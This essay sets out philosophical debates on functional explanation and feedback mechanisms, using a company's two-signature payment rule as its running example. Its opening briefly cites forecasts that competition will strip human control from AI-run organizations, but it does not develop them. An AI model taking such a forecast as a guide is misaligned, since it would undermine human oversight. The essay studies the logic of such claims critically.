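# When an organization's survival explains its features: functional explanation, feedback mechanisms and the case of human oversight in AI-run institutions

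## What it means to explain an organization's trait by its effects

A functional explanation explains a feature of an organization or society by what the feature does. Anthropologists and sociologists based much of their theory on such explanations until the late 1960s. Philosophers of science have disputed their logic since the 1950s, and economists use them more often than they admit. The same reasoning now appears in forecasts about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect competition to remove human control from organizations run by AI systems, because organizations without it would outperform the rest. In all these fields, the weak point is the step from showing that a feature has a useful effect to concluding that the feature exists because of that effect.

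Take a company with a rule that two people must sign every large payment. Most people there would say that the rule exists because it prevents fraud: an employee who wants to send money to himself now needs an accomplice. But someone who asks why the company has the rule could be asking any of these things:

- why the company introduced the rule (its origin)
- why the company still has it (its persistence)
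- why so many companies have it (its prevalence)
- whether it does any good (its benefit)

If the rule does stop fraud, "it prevents fraud" correctly describes the rule's benefit. It explains why the rule was introduced only if whoever introduced it expected it to stop fraud and chose it for that reason. They may instead have copied it from a former employer, or accepted it because a bank made it a condition of a loan. If they did choose it to reduce fraud, that expectation explains their decision even if the rule turned out to be useless. This is an intentional explanation because it cites the effects people expected when they chose the rule, rather than the effects it actually had.

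To explain why the rule persists, we must instead add a causal path from the frauds it prevented back to the rule. For example, the directors might check the loss figures each year and leave the rule alone because losses are low. Without some such path, the rule could stop a great deal of fraud and still be dropped when a new finance director wants faster payments, or it could stop none and last for decades because nobody has the job of abolishing rules. The rule might have become common because companies copied it from competitors that visibly lost less money, or because companies without it went bankrupt more often. But if a regulator imposed it on all of them at once, its actual effect on fraud need not have played any part.

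A trait is any lasting feature of an organization, such as a rule, a structure or a routine. In the strict sense, a functional explanation explains a trait by the trait's own effects. The feedback mechanism is the causal process by which such an effect keeps the trait in place or spreads it. The literature uses the term "functional explanation" more loosely. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, finds no consensus and traces the nearest thing to a standard definition to debates of the 1950s and early 1960s. Under that definition, one explains an institution by identifying the functions it performs, over time, within a wider system. The benefits need not reach the whole system. A rule requiring two signatures on payments might survive because it benefits the finance department, even if delayed payments cost the company more than fraud would.

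### Motives and functions

People who follow a rule usually have a reason for following it, but that reason may have little to do with what the rule achieves. The American sociologist Robert Merton supplied the terms that later writers use for this distinction. In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), he defined a function as a consequence that helps a specified unit (a person, a group or a social system) adapt or adjust. A function is manifest if people intend it, and latent if they neither intend nor recognize it. Merton wanted to stop sociologists from inferring functions from motives, since the two vary independently.

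One of Merton's examples is the Hopi rain ceremony. Observers who knew that the ceremony does not produce rain tended to call it superstition without investigating further. Merton objected that this label does not explain the behaviour. He pointed out that the ceremony regularly brings scattered members of the group together in a common activity, which strengthens their identity as a group. He wanted sociologists to study modern workplaces in the same way. When they study a new wage plan, they should ask whether it reduces labour turnover, as management hopes, and also how it affects the workers' trade union.

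The two-signature rule could have a latent function too. Suppose the second signatory always comes from another department, so that each department learns what the other is buying and they stop ordering the same equipment twice. The saving is real, but if nobody planned it or has noticed it, it is hard to see how it could keep the rule in place. Merton's treatment of the Hopi ceremony has a similar gap. He identifies a benefit, group unity, that talk of "inertia" had hidden, but he doesn't trace how that unity brings people back for the next ceremony. Perhaps people turn up because they feel attached to the group, but that is a further claim and needs its own evidence.

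Many cases fall between Merton's two categories because people who did not intend a benefit come to notice it. Jackson doubts that many functions stay hidden for long, because if outside academics can identify them, the people who gain or lose by them probably can too, at least in part. Once the two departments notice the savings, they can cite them to defend the rule, and the savings start to influence their decisions about it.

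The social theorist Jon Elster discusses a much stronger thesis as "Malinowski's principle", after the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. According to AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of Elster's essay, the principle is that every social phenomenon has beneficial consequences, whether or not anyone intends or recognizes them, and that these consequences explain the phenomenon. Malinowski tied these benefits to human needs. According to the preface of his *A Scientific Theory of Culture and Other Essays* (1961), he was convinced that basic needs, and the possibilities of satisfying them, determine cultural phenomena.

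According to the University of Minnesota Duluth's *Sociological Theory* course notes, Merton did not accept that whatever exists must serve an important function or that the item serving it is indispensable, and he looked for "functional alternatives". The encyclopedia article *Functionalism in Sociology* similarly objects that the needs Malinowski described are so general that he never shows why only particular cultural arrangements could meet them.

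### Why a need does not explain this particular trait

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave that complaint an exact form in 1959. He treated an explanation as an argument from which one can deduce the thing explained. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, reproduces Hempel's scheme for explaining a trait by its function. Filled in with the two-signature rule, it runs:

1. The company works adequately under present conditions.
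2. It works adequately under those conditions only if losses from fraud stay low.
3. If the company had a two-signature rule, losses from fraud would stay low.
4. Therefore the company has a two-signature rule.

The conclusion does not follow. Steps 1 and 2 establish that losses are low, and step 3 gives one way to keep them low. Surprise audits or a call from the bank to the managing director before it releases a large sum might work as well. A different trait that would have had the same beneficial effect is called a functional equivalent, and as long as one exists, the premises do not establish that the original trait is present. Let N be "the need is met" and T be "the trait is present". Inferring T from N and "if T then N", as in Hempel's scheme, is invalid. Replacing the second premise with "if N then T" makes the inference valid, but that premise is typically false, because something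 else could also meet the need.

Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, took the second course. His example was chlorophyll, without which, as far as anyone knew, green plants could not carry out photosynthesis. Cummins answers with counterexamples. Surgeons have kept blood circulating with artificial pumps, so circulation does not require a heart. Restricting the claim to normal circumstances, without surgery, does not help with the left kidney, whose function is to clear waste from the blood, because a person with a healthy right kidney does not need it for that. Organizations often duplicate controls in the same way. A company with both a two-signature rule and a monthly check of its accounts against the bank's records might be able to drop either one without losing more to fraud, in which case neither is necessary.

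We can infer only that the company must have some means of keeping fraud low. Why it has this particular one depends on its history, which alternatives people considered, what they cost and what the bank would accept.

### Describing how a system works

Cummins thought that even a valid deduction would not have been enough for an explanation. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building is that tall. In his view, people who explain the heart's presence by what it does make the same mistake, because what the heart does is causally irrelevant to how it got there.

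Cummins allows an exception for things that people make. The upright piece of a sundial is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time, and this is a good explanation because it gives the maker's reason for putting it there. The cause was the maker's belief about the shadow. Cummins then supposes that the "sundial" is really a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time is still its function, by long use, but that function does not explain how it got there, because nobody put it there for that purpose. The example concerns origin, however. If the villagers had once stopped a builder from carting the stone away because they wanted to keep their clock, its use would help to explain why it is still there. The same would be true of a payment rule that began by accident, if people had kept it because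 it was useful.

Cummins himself proposes that naming a part's function helps explain what the containing system can do, rather than why the part exists. An assembly line can make its product because each worker or machine completes one task and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker may be able to do many things, but his function on the line is whatever one has to mention to explain how the line makes its product. In general, a part has the function of doing F, relative to some analysis of what the system can do, if the part can do F and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by citing that ability. For the company, the analysis would explain how it pays suppliers without losing money to its own staff: a clerk matches the invoice to the order, one manager signs, a second signs after checking the account number, and the bank refuses any payment with only one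 signature.

On this view, it is easy for something to have a function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to what the pipe does, so it seems to have a function. Cummins replies that the choice of capacity to analyse depends on what one wants to explain, and that the analysis is not very useful unless the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind. The two-signature rule has many functions in this sense, such as slowing payments for a treasurer who wants to hold on to cash. Identifying these functions doesn't explain why the company adopted the rule or why it lasts. A consultant can therefore correctly explain how every control in a company works and still have no evidence about what keeps any of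 them in place.

### Functional arguments in economics

Economists have mostly avoided the word "function", which they associate with sociology, but Jackson finds functional reasoning throughout their work. Theorems in welfare economics show that perfectly competitive markets produce outcomes in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Jackson observes that it is easy to move from this claim about benefit to explaining actual markets by their efficiency. That explanation is a claim about why markets arose or are common, and it does not follow from the theorems.

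The step is easier to see in theories of particular institutions. One school holds that property rights emerge when they bring a net gain by making people bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. Oliver Williamson argued that firms and other non-market organizations exist because they do better than markets when the costs of dealing through markets are high enough. Jackson notes that the property-rights theory leaves open how the social gain acts on the individuals who would have to set up the rights. Williamson's feedback mechanism is "none too clearly specified" and may include deliberate choice, learning and natural selection. Among older institutional economists, Thorstein Veblen seems to have combined selection with learning, while John Commons relied on conscious decisions, above all legislation. Marxist writers, though hostile to functionalist sociology, explain institutions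 by their benefits to the ruling class. The chapter *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* adds Émile Durkheim's view that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity. It argues that such explanations are widespread in some of the best current social science and sometimes compelling.

Jackson argues that functional reasoning cannot provide a full causal explanation but can be a step towards one, and that economists who commit early to a single mechanism may overlook others that matter as much. This is reasonable advice for starting an inquiry, but it helps less with predicting what an organization will do next, because different mechanisms lead to different predictions. Directors who keep the two-signature rule because they watch the fraud figures can drop it soon after it stops working. But if the rule is common only because companies without it went bankrupt,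 nothing in that process makes the survivors drop it, so it could outlast its usefulness by many years.

### Why the reasoning works in biology

"Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood" sounds as if an effect could produce its own cause. Natural selection explains how the statement can be true. The hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, which helped those animals survive and leave offspring that inherited hearts. The effect that explains an animal's heart is therefore the past pumping of its ancestors' hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes accounts of this kind, in which a trait's functions causally explain its existence or maintenance in a population by way of natural selection.

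Selection involves more than a loop in which an effect helps sustain its cause. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* describes a pebble in a stream that props up a rock, while the rock keeps the current from washing the pebble away. The pebble stays in place because it props up the rock, but hardly anyone would call that its function. In selection, things with the feature also reproduce more successfully than competing things without it.

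Cummins denies that even this explains why an organism has a trait. An animal has the parts that its inherited genetic plan specifies, and the success of animals with that plan does not alter the plan. Selection can only remove some plans from the set. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of selection reply that it makes the trait more common in the population and so explains why a given member has it. For companies, the dispute comes down to the difference between how a feature originates and how common it is. If companies without a two-signature rule fail more often, the rule's effect on fraud helps to explain why most surviving companies have it, but not how any one of them first adopted it, which a founder may have done on a whim.

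A trait can also persist for a different reason than the one that made it spread. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, later helped to regulate temperature, and now persist in some populations because they serve for flight. A biologist who looked only at present use would get the early history wrong. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that Hempel's problem of functional equivalents affects explanations by selection as well, since a trait's function alone cannot show why it became prevalent rather than another that would have served equally well. Part of the answer must lie in which variants were present to compete.

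Biologists can rely on inheritance, but a company that avoids bankruptcy does not automatically produce more companies with the same payment rules. For those rules to spread, the company has to grow, open branches or find imitators. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the ideas of ancestry and replication behind Ruth Millikan's influential selection theory apply outside biology at all. Anyone who explains an organization's trait by its effects therefore has to identify the process that takes the place of inheritance and unequal reproduction.

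## Elster's demand for a feedback mechanism

Jon Elster turned the missing process into a formal requirement. On his definition, the function Y of an institution or pattern of behaviour X, for a group Z, explains X if and only if:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognize Y, or at least do not recognize that X causes it.
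5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

X has to be something that lasts or recurs. Elster gives the reason in an essay in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986). An effect comes too late to explain the single event that caused it, but behaviour today can have consequences that maintain similar behaviour tomorrow. The definition therefore covers why a trait persists but not how it began.

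Let X be the two-signature rule, Y lower losses from fraud and Z the company's owners. The accounts may show that the rule reduced losses by more than the cost of delayed payments. That would satisfy the first two conditions. But if the founder introduced the rule to stop fraud, the third condition fails and the explanation is intentional. Elster accepts intentional explanations but wants to keep them separate from explanations by effects that nobody planned.

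The rule's unnoticed benefit, that departments stop ordering the same equipment twice, fits the definition better and meets the first four conditions. To meet the fifth, we need to explain how the benefit keeps the rule in place. Suppose head office reviews procedures only in departments that overspend. Departments with the rule waste less on duplicate orders and stay within budget, so head office leaves them alone and the rule survives. The saving then maintains the rule through the departments that benefit, without anyone knowing it. We could test this explanation by checking whether departments that overspent for some unrelated reason lost the rule more often.

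The third and fourth conditions restrict Elster's definition to what Merton called latent functions. The definition therefore excludes directors who keep the rule because they have seen low loss figures, since they know what the rule does. But an explanation that cites these directors also depends on feedback.

Most functional claims come with evidence for the first two conditions and take the fifth for granted. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of seminar notes with comments by the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright, contains a simple example. A student mentions a finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school, and suspects that social class accounts for it. Wright replies that this is a doubt about whether breakfast has the effect. A functional explanation would add that children eat breakfast because it has this effect, so someone would have to show how doing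 well at school leads them to keep eating it. Elster is willing to assume that the effect is real and asks about the feedback.

Elster finds the same gap in a Marxist explanation of technical change. When wages rise relative to the price of machinery, firms tend to adopt inventions that save labour. Marxists explained this by its benefit to capital as a whole, since such inventions reduce the demand for labour and so hold wages down. He objects that capital has no "eyes that see and hands that move". Individual capitalists choose the machines, and nobody has suggested that they do so as an organized class. The explanation also does not account for the many needs of capital that go unmet.

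### Three strengths of functional claim

In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Elster separated three claims that writers on institutions often run together:

- The *weak functional paradigm* is that institutions and patterns of behaviour often have effects that benefit a dominant economic or political structure, that nobody intended, and that the beneficiaries do not trace to their source.
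- The *main functional paradigm* is that when an institution has a latent function of this kind, the function explains why the institution exists.
- The *strong functional paradigm* is that every institution has a function that explains it.

Hardly anyone would dispute the weak claim. The strong claim is close to what Elster calls Malinowski's principle. Elster mainly criticizes the step from the weak claim to the main claim, from saying that a feature has a benefit to saying that it exists because of that benefit.

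Wright illustrates the step with commodity fetishism, Marx's idea that people in a market economy mistake relationships between people for relationships between things. Someone might add that this illusion helps keep capitalism stable. Wright says Elster could accept that as long as the effect is treated as a lucky accident, but would object to the further claim that the illusion exists partly because it keeps capitalism stable.

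The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs questions how much follows from rejecting the main paradigm. His *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado* (1986), the Spanish translation of a 1982 article, restates the weak paradigm so that it covers all institutions instead of many. The weak and main paradigms then together imply the strong one. He regards the weak paradigm as so vague that it is trivially true, so the other two are either both true or both false, and he thinks both are false. But their equivalents in biology would be false too. Biologists accept that selection may not yet have shaped a trait, and that some of a trait's benefits, such as helping the group survive, may play no part in explaining it. They still explain many traits by their effects, because they have a mechanism that makes sense of those cases.

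This correction is fair, because one can reject the main paradigm as a universal rule and still think that a particular function explains a particular payment rule. Van Parijs quotes a much stronger claim that Elster made in 1982, that functional analysis has no place in the social sciences because they have no counterpart to the theory of natural selection. To defend that claim, Elster would have to show that no social process can make a feature persist because of its effects, and Van Parijs points out that Elster's own footnotes mention some that might.

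### Benefits that arrive by accident or from a shared cause

In his 1986 essay in Roemer's collection, Elster gives two reasons why a trait's real benefit may not explain the trait. The benefit may be an accident, or a third factor may produce both the trait and the benefit. He calls ignoring these possibilities naive functionalism, and thinks it is the kind of functionalism most common in Marx and later Marxists.

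Elster's example of a third factor draws on the French historian Paul Veyne. In classical antiquity, poor subjects tended to accept their position, which was useful to their rulers. On Veyne's account, people who could not change their situation adjusted their beliefs to make it bearable, without the rulers bringing this about. They did so where inequality was severe, and severe inequality also made their resignation useful to the rulers. Resignation would therefore appear wherever it was useful, even though its usefulness did not cause it.

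Something similar could happen with payment rules. As a company grows, it hires a finance manager who writes procedures for everything, including a two-signature rule. Growth also means employees no longer all know each other, which makes fraud easier and the rule more useful. We would then find the rule mostly in companies that need it, even if every finance manager had copied it from a textbook without thinking about fraud.

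### Choosing the period and the beneficiary

A writer who is free to choose any period and any beneficiary can find a benefit in almost anything. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, accuses Marxist writers of doing this with the state. If the state helps capitalists, it serves their interests. If it acts against their short-term interests, it must be protecting their long-term ones. Elster summarizes this as "Heads I win, tails you lose." Writers can also vary whose interests count, and almost any policy serves at least one of the candidates. According to the seminar notes in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, Elster distinguishes three: the individual capitalist's profits, the interests of the capitalist class, and the interests of capital itself. The class may need to restrain greedy individuals, and capital may need to distance itself from the class to keep its legitimacy.

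The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's functional explanations against Elster, agrees with much of this criticism. Cohen (1986), in *Réplica a "marxismo funcionalismo y teoría de juegos" de Elster*, again a translation of an article from 1982, considers the claim that the modern state exists to sustain capitalism. Laws that directly favour capitalists support this claim, but welfare services and legal protections for trade unions seem to count against it. These might help capitalism indirectly, but defenders of the claim have to argue that they do. Cohen complains that they rarely say what evidence would count against their claim. He also says that once they are satisfied that a policy is useful to capitalism, they treat its usefulness as the explanation for it, without noticing that this is a different claim.

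Van Parijs replies that this misuse of long-run explanations is no reason to reject all of them. He is right, and we can prevent the misuse by stating the hypothesis in advance. If we say that the two-signature rule benefits the owners by reducing losses over five years, we can check whether it does. We would be proposing a different hypothesis if we switched to ten years, or to benefits for the finance department, after seeing the result. This precaution makes the first two conditions testable but doesn't help us test the fifth.

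### The exception for competing firms

Elster made an exception to his 1982 ban for models of natural selection that explain market behaviour by competition between firms. The seminar notes quote him as saying that "there can be no objection" to such a model.

Cohen's 1978 account of growing factories, reprinted in Roemer's volume, shows how such a case could meet all five conditions. Suppose larger factories produce more cheaply but no manager in the industry knows this. Some managers expand anyway, for the prestige of a big plant or to calm quarrels among their colleagues. The firms that expand undercut the others and take their customers. Lower cost is an effect of size, it benefits the large firms, and nobody intended or recognized it. It maintains large size in the industry because it keeps large firms in business. Cohen adds that the savings explain the change in the industry as a whole,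 although we could not say of any one firm that it grew because of them.

Elster presents the exception as narrow compared with the many cases where nothing resembles natural selection. It still applies to much of what people who study businesses want to explain, provided that the benefit goes to the firm that has the trait. Competition cannot explain labour-saving machinery by the machinery's effect on general wages, because lower wages everywhere help a firm's rivals just as much. The trait must also affect costs or sales enough to influence which firms survive.

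The exception is hard to reconcile with another of Elster's principles, methodological individualism, which holds that social phenomena can in principle always be explained in terms of individuals. Van Parijs thinks that selection among social systems plainly violates this principle. Wright answers that, for firms, the market selects through the decisions of managers, owners, buyers and sellers. The explanation remains functional because those people need not have chosen the winning trait for the sake of profit. Wright seems right, at least where customers and lenders decide which firms survive.

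By 1986 Elster had become more doubtful about the exception. He referred readers to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter for a "vigorous rebuttal" of a literal analogy with natural selection, and argued that social conditions usually change too fast for institutions to adapt to them.

### Evidence without a known mechanism

Cohen agrees with Elster that a benefit is not yet an explanation. He imagines ten communities without a religion, each about to fall apart for want of one. A prophet visits them all, and only one accepts his teaching, because its members like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion and has one, but it did not adopt the religion because it needed it. (Why every community still standing is religious is another question, and there the need does matter, since the nine perished for lack of a religion.)

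Cohen disagrees about what further evidence is required, and he begins by restating what a functional explanation claims. Suppose factories grow and their costs then fall. Before any factory grew, it was already true that growth would reduce costs, and this fact could explain why the factories grew. The fall in costs cannot explain the growth, because it came later. Cohen calls the law behind such an explanation a consequence law. It has roughly the form (E → F) → E, which means that whenever an event of type E would bring about an event of type F, an event of type E occurs. For the payment rule, the law would be that companies adopt two signatures, within some stated period, whenever doing so would reduce their losses from fraud.

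Cohen thinks that enough varied cases can support such a law before anyone knows the mechanism. Suppose a man dies after a dinner, and the other guests suspect something he ate. They could cut the body open and look for poison, which Cohen compares to Elster's method. Or they could find out what each guest ate and who else fell ill. His biological example is insects that regularly develop resistance to the pesticides people use on them. An observer who knew nothing of genetics or evolution could reasonably conclude that they develop resistance because it protects them. More generally, Cohen holds that the mass of evidence for adaptation justified people before Darwin in believing that organisms have useful features because those features are useful.

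The obvious worry is Elster's third factor. Cohen answers that ordinary causal laws face the same problem and that researchers can test for it. Invented figures for 200 companies show what a test would involve. The table gives the number that have the two-signature rule.

| | Rule would reduce fraud | Rule would not reduce fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Small companies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
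| All companies | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

In the bottom row, the rule is nine times as common where it would help, but the rows above show that company size accounts for the whole difference. Every large company has the rule whether or not it would help, and no small company has it even where it would. The table therefore doesn't support the consequence law, which would have passed this test if the difference had remained among companies of the same size. Nor can anyone observe what the rule would have done in a company without it, so we have to estimate that from similar companies that have it.

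Elster conceded a good deal to this argument. In his 1986 essay he calls Cohen's proposal hard to fault in principle, but adds that even a true consequence law might not explain a particular case. If rulers would have talked their subjects into resignation whenever it did not arise by itself, resignation would reliably occur when it was useful. But where people had already resigned themselves, the rulers' interest would not be the reason. Similarly, a bank might impose a two-signature rule on every borrower with high losses, but a cautious founder might already have introduced the rule at one of them.

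His remaining objections are practical. Cohen's main subject, the succession of economic systems, offers far too few cases, and the rise of capitalism may be the only instance of the law supposed to explain it. "Beneficial" is too vague to test, and "optimal" is so demanding that it is hard to tell when a system has met it. In any case, a researcher does better to look for the mechanism than for more examples. Cohen himself admits that historical materialism, Marx's theory of history, is at best where natural history stood before Darwin, and he is not convinced it has got that far.

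Cohen's method is more promising for organizations than for the economic systems he cared about, because there are many companies and one can often measure a benefit, such as lower fraud losses, in money. The objections about the number of cases and the vagueness of benefits are therefore much weaker. There is still reason to look for the mechanism, and Elster allows that one can find it piece by piece. He imagines a society in which upward social mobility brings able people into the ruling class and makes the regime prosper. Prosperity creates openings for others to rise. It also wins the regime acceptance, so people try to better themselves individually instead of rebelling. Both the openings and the ambitions lead to more mobility. A researcher might at first know only that mobility occurs when it would bring prosperity. Learning that prosperity also creates openings and acceptance would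 improve the explanation and reduce the risk of mistaking a coincidence for a cause. Tracing the chain back to mobility would complete the loop and give an ordinary causal explanation.

Elster concludes that insisting on the full loop is "excessively purist" in principle but the only workable strategy in practice. Van Parijs sides with him. Cohen permits functional explanations before the mechanism is known if suitable evidence supports them, but Van Parijs thinks that fields unable to run experiments necessarily lack that evidence. This is persuasive for whole societies, but it seems too strong for companies, because events outside a company's control sometimes provide some of the evidence an experiment would.

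The philosopher Harold Kincaid gives reason to take such events seriously. In *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, he observes that functional explanations look suspect because they usually invoke the purposes or needs of a society or group, which need not be anyone's explicit purposes, but he holds that ordinary causal evidence can show that a trait persists because of its effect. For example, some banks might begin to block payments to unverified accounts, so that the two-signature rule no longer prevents any fraud for their customers. If those customers then abandon the rule much more often than comparable companies at other banks, its effect on fraud was probably helping to keep it in place. We would have learned this without knowing whether directors, auditors or clerks were responsible.

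The comparison could still mislead us. Perhaps the same banks also stopped requiring two signatures as a condition of a loan, and their customers dropped the rule for that reason. We would think of that possibility only if we knew something about how companies come to have such rules. So Kincaid is right that we can have good evidence of feedback without tracing every link in it, but we learn which rival explanations to rule out by asking Elster's question about mechanisms.

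### When the costs come before the benefits

Another part of Elster's time-horizon argument would hold even if everyone fixed the period and the beneficiary in advance. Suppose an institution survives only because of its effects on some group, which are harmful at first and beneficial later. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster argues that the early harm should make the institution disappear or change before the benefit arrives. Only someone who foresees the later benefit can accept the early harm to get it. An appeal to long-run benefits therefore implies that somebody planned them, and without evidence of a plan it amounts to a conspiracy theory.

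Van Parijs answers with the lapwing, a bird that pretends to be injured to draw predators away from its nest. This behaviour lowers the adult's chance of survival but raises that of its young, and natural selection has preserved it although no bird needs to understand it. Since Elster did not limit his claim to human societies, one such case is enough to refute it as a universal statement.

The example works because selection responds to how many descendants a bird leaves, so a trait that endangers the parent can still be selected if it helps more chicks survive. Van Parijs grants that this is different when people keep a practice because they have found its results satisfactory. Severe early losses may then end the practice before the gains arrive. Even if the gains arrive, people have to connect them with the practice, which is unlikely after a long delay.

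A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the feedback process. A two-signature rule costs a company 20,000 a year in delays. Each year there is a one in ten chance that an employee attempts a fraud of 500,000, which the rule would stop. The rule therefore saves an average of 50,000 a year and is worth having. But the chance that no one attempts such a fraud in the first five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In more than half of such companies, directors who review the rule after five years will have seen only its costs, and they may well abolish it. Elster's argument holds in this case because the rule's benefit does not ensure its survival.

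Now suppose that directors never review the rule, and that a fraud of that size bankrupts a company. After ten years only about 35 per cent of the companies without the rule are still in business (0.9¹⁰), while those with it have lost at most 20,000 a year. The rule becomes more common although nobody foresaw the benefit, as with the lapwing's trick. But if margins are so thin that an extra 20,000 a year would ruin a company, those with the rule will fail first, long before most of their rivals suffer the fraud it would have prevented.

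## Stinchcombe's model of the causal loop

Elster's fifth condition demands a feedback loop but leaves its construction open. The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had already drawn one in 1968. Stinchcombe (1987), in *Constructing Social Theories*, a later printing of that book, treats functional explanation as one of three kinds of "complex causal structure", alongside explanations from population numbers and from history. As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, quote him, an explanation is functional if the consequences of a behaviour or social arrangement are "essential elements of the causes of that behavior". His model has three parts:

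- The *structure* is the trait to be explained.
- The *homeostatic variable* is the condition that the structure helps to keep steady, as sweating helps to keep body temperature steady.
- The *tension* is whatever pushes that condition away from its steady level.

Stinchcombe illustrates the model with Malinowski's theory of magic. Malinowski compared two kinds of fishing in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. In a passage that *Anxiety and Ritual* reproduces, he reports that villagers on the inner lagoon caught plenty of fish by poisoning them, without danger or uncertainty. Fishing on the open sea was dangerous, and the islanders practised elaborate magic for it. Malinowski's theory is that people become anxious when they have done all they can and still cannot control the result, and that performing the rites gives them the confidence to get on with the work.

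Faia (1986), in *Patterns of adaptation*, sets out the model's causal arrows. The structure is magic, the homeostatic variable is anxiety and the tension is the real uncertainty of the environment. A more dangerous sea makes people more anxious, anxious people perform more magic, and the magic calms them. The loop consists of the two arrows between magic and anxiety. The danger acts on the loop from outside, since magic doesn't make the sea safer. Faia compares the loop to the regulator on a steam boiler, where a disturbance in pressure moves a valve that reduces the disturbance.

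A company's payment controls fit the same pattern. The structure is the time staff spend checking payments, the homeostatic variable is the level of fraud losses, and the tension is the number of people trying to defraud the company. When that number rises, losses increase, which leads the company to check more, and the extra checking reduces losses. Stinchcombe calls the effect of losses on checking a reverse causal link.

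### What can serve as a reverse link

Stinchcombe thought that a "wide variety of social, psychological, and biological processes" could supply this link. He concluded that functional explanations are a special case of causal explanation and no more mysterious than other kinds. Eva Williams, a student in Erik Olin Wright's seminar, suspects in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* that Elster missed this. She counts five processes on Stinchcombe's list besides natural selection, which Elster had allowed for.

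Stinchcombe calls them "social selection processes", using "selection" more broadly than biologists do. In one of them, according to Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, a behaviour pleases other people, who reward it with status, favours in return or access to something they control. A clerk who checks account numbers carefully might save her colleagues from embarrassing mistakes, and they might repay her with help at busy times. She then has a reason to keep checking even if she never sees the fraud figures. Another student, Matt Dimick, observes that most of the processes on the list make people repeat a practice once they have tried it, whatever their reason for trying it. He notes one exception, which one could also read as an intentional explanation.

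A list of possible links doesn't establish that any of them operates in a given case. For loops that work like a thermostat, Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa specify what to look for: a target, a monitor that compares conditions with the target, and something that acts on the difference. In the company, these might be a normal level of losses, an accountant who reports each month's figure, and a manager who orders more checks when it is high. If the accountant leaves and nobody takes over the report, the checks may reduce fraud as well as before, but losses no longer affect how much checking the company does. (Competition between firms can do without a monitor, because a bankrupt firm disappears whether or not anyone has studied its accounts.)

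In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), Elster wrote that supplying the mechanism behind a functional explanation amounts to replacing it with a non-functional one. Wright disagrees, pointing out that Elster accepts functional explanations in biology even though they contain the same kind of causal feedback. Stinchcombe's model supports Wright. Every arrow in it represents an ordinary cause, and the explanation is functional because the arrows form a loop.

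### One end, several means

Stinchcombe borrowed the term "equifinality" from the psychologist Fritz Heider for the way some systems reach the same end by different means. For example, a commuter who finds one road closed takes another. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa equate Stinchcombe's idea with two marks of goal-directed behaviour that philosophers have described: persistence, the tendency to correct errors and get back on course, and plasticity, the ability to reach a goal by various routes from various starting points. A heat-seeking missile has both, so neither requires a mind.

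Stinchcombe treats substitution between means as evidence that an effect matters, whereas Hempel had treated the existence of other means as an obstacle to functional explanation. Suppose a company's second signatory goes on long leave, so the directors start surprise audits. When the auditor resigns, they arrange for the bank to telephone before releasing large sums. Each control has a different history, but all have the same effect, and the company finds a new way to produce it whenever the old one fails.

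One of Wright's students asks which of the several means has causal priority. Wright answers that none does, because the consequence explains the whole set of possible means, while chance may settle which of them people use. This is a good answer, but explaining why the company has two signatures this year still requires knowing who was on leave.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa classify Stinchcombe's kind of loop as an account of how something works. As with Cummins's assembly line, such an account leaves open why the thing is there. A thermostat explains why the furnace is on tonight, but not why the house has central heating. Similarly, the loop from losses to checking can explain why staff spend sixteen hours on checks this month rather than eight, even if the company has a checking procedure only because its founder brought one from a former employer. The loop explains the procedure's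 survival only if the company would have dropped the procedure had it stopped working.

### Signs that an effect sustains a structure

Since the reverse link is often hard to observe, Stinchcombe looked for indirect signs of it. One is that the structure does more when the tension rises. He took from Malinowski the prediction that societies will concentrate magic where they have the least control over the environment. The contrast between lagoon and open sea supports this. In the company, we would expect more checking in months when fraudsters are more active.

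Checking can rise with the threat of fraud even if nobody is responding to that threat. When a company makes more payments in December, staff spend more hours checking them, and fraudsters also have more opportunities. Comparing hours per payment would correct for the number of payments. Malinowski's comparison has the same weakness, because lagoon and coastal villages may have differed in other ways that affected their rituals.

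Stinchcombe's other sign is that people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for a structure, and it keeps working when those reasons do not apply. He thinks that some unrecognized consequence is then probably sustaining it. For example, three managers might give different reasons why payments need a second signature. One cites the insurance policy, which lapsed years ago. Another thinks the bank requires it, although the bank has dropped the requirement. The third believes the auditors asked for it, but they never did. Since the rule persists though none of these reasons holds, Stinchcombe would look for some other effect of the rule that sustains it.

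Matt Desmond, another of the students, objects that people can have many reasons for the same practice. Some Trobriand islanders might perform a rite to please the gods and others to meet a partner, and both groups could be telling the truth. Wright accepts that fifty motives might together explain a ritual. But if the ritual stays the same for generations while the motives keep changing, he thinks its stability needs a further explanation, which could be a psychological effect on the participants rather than a benefit to society.

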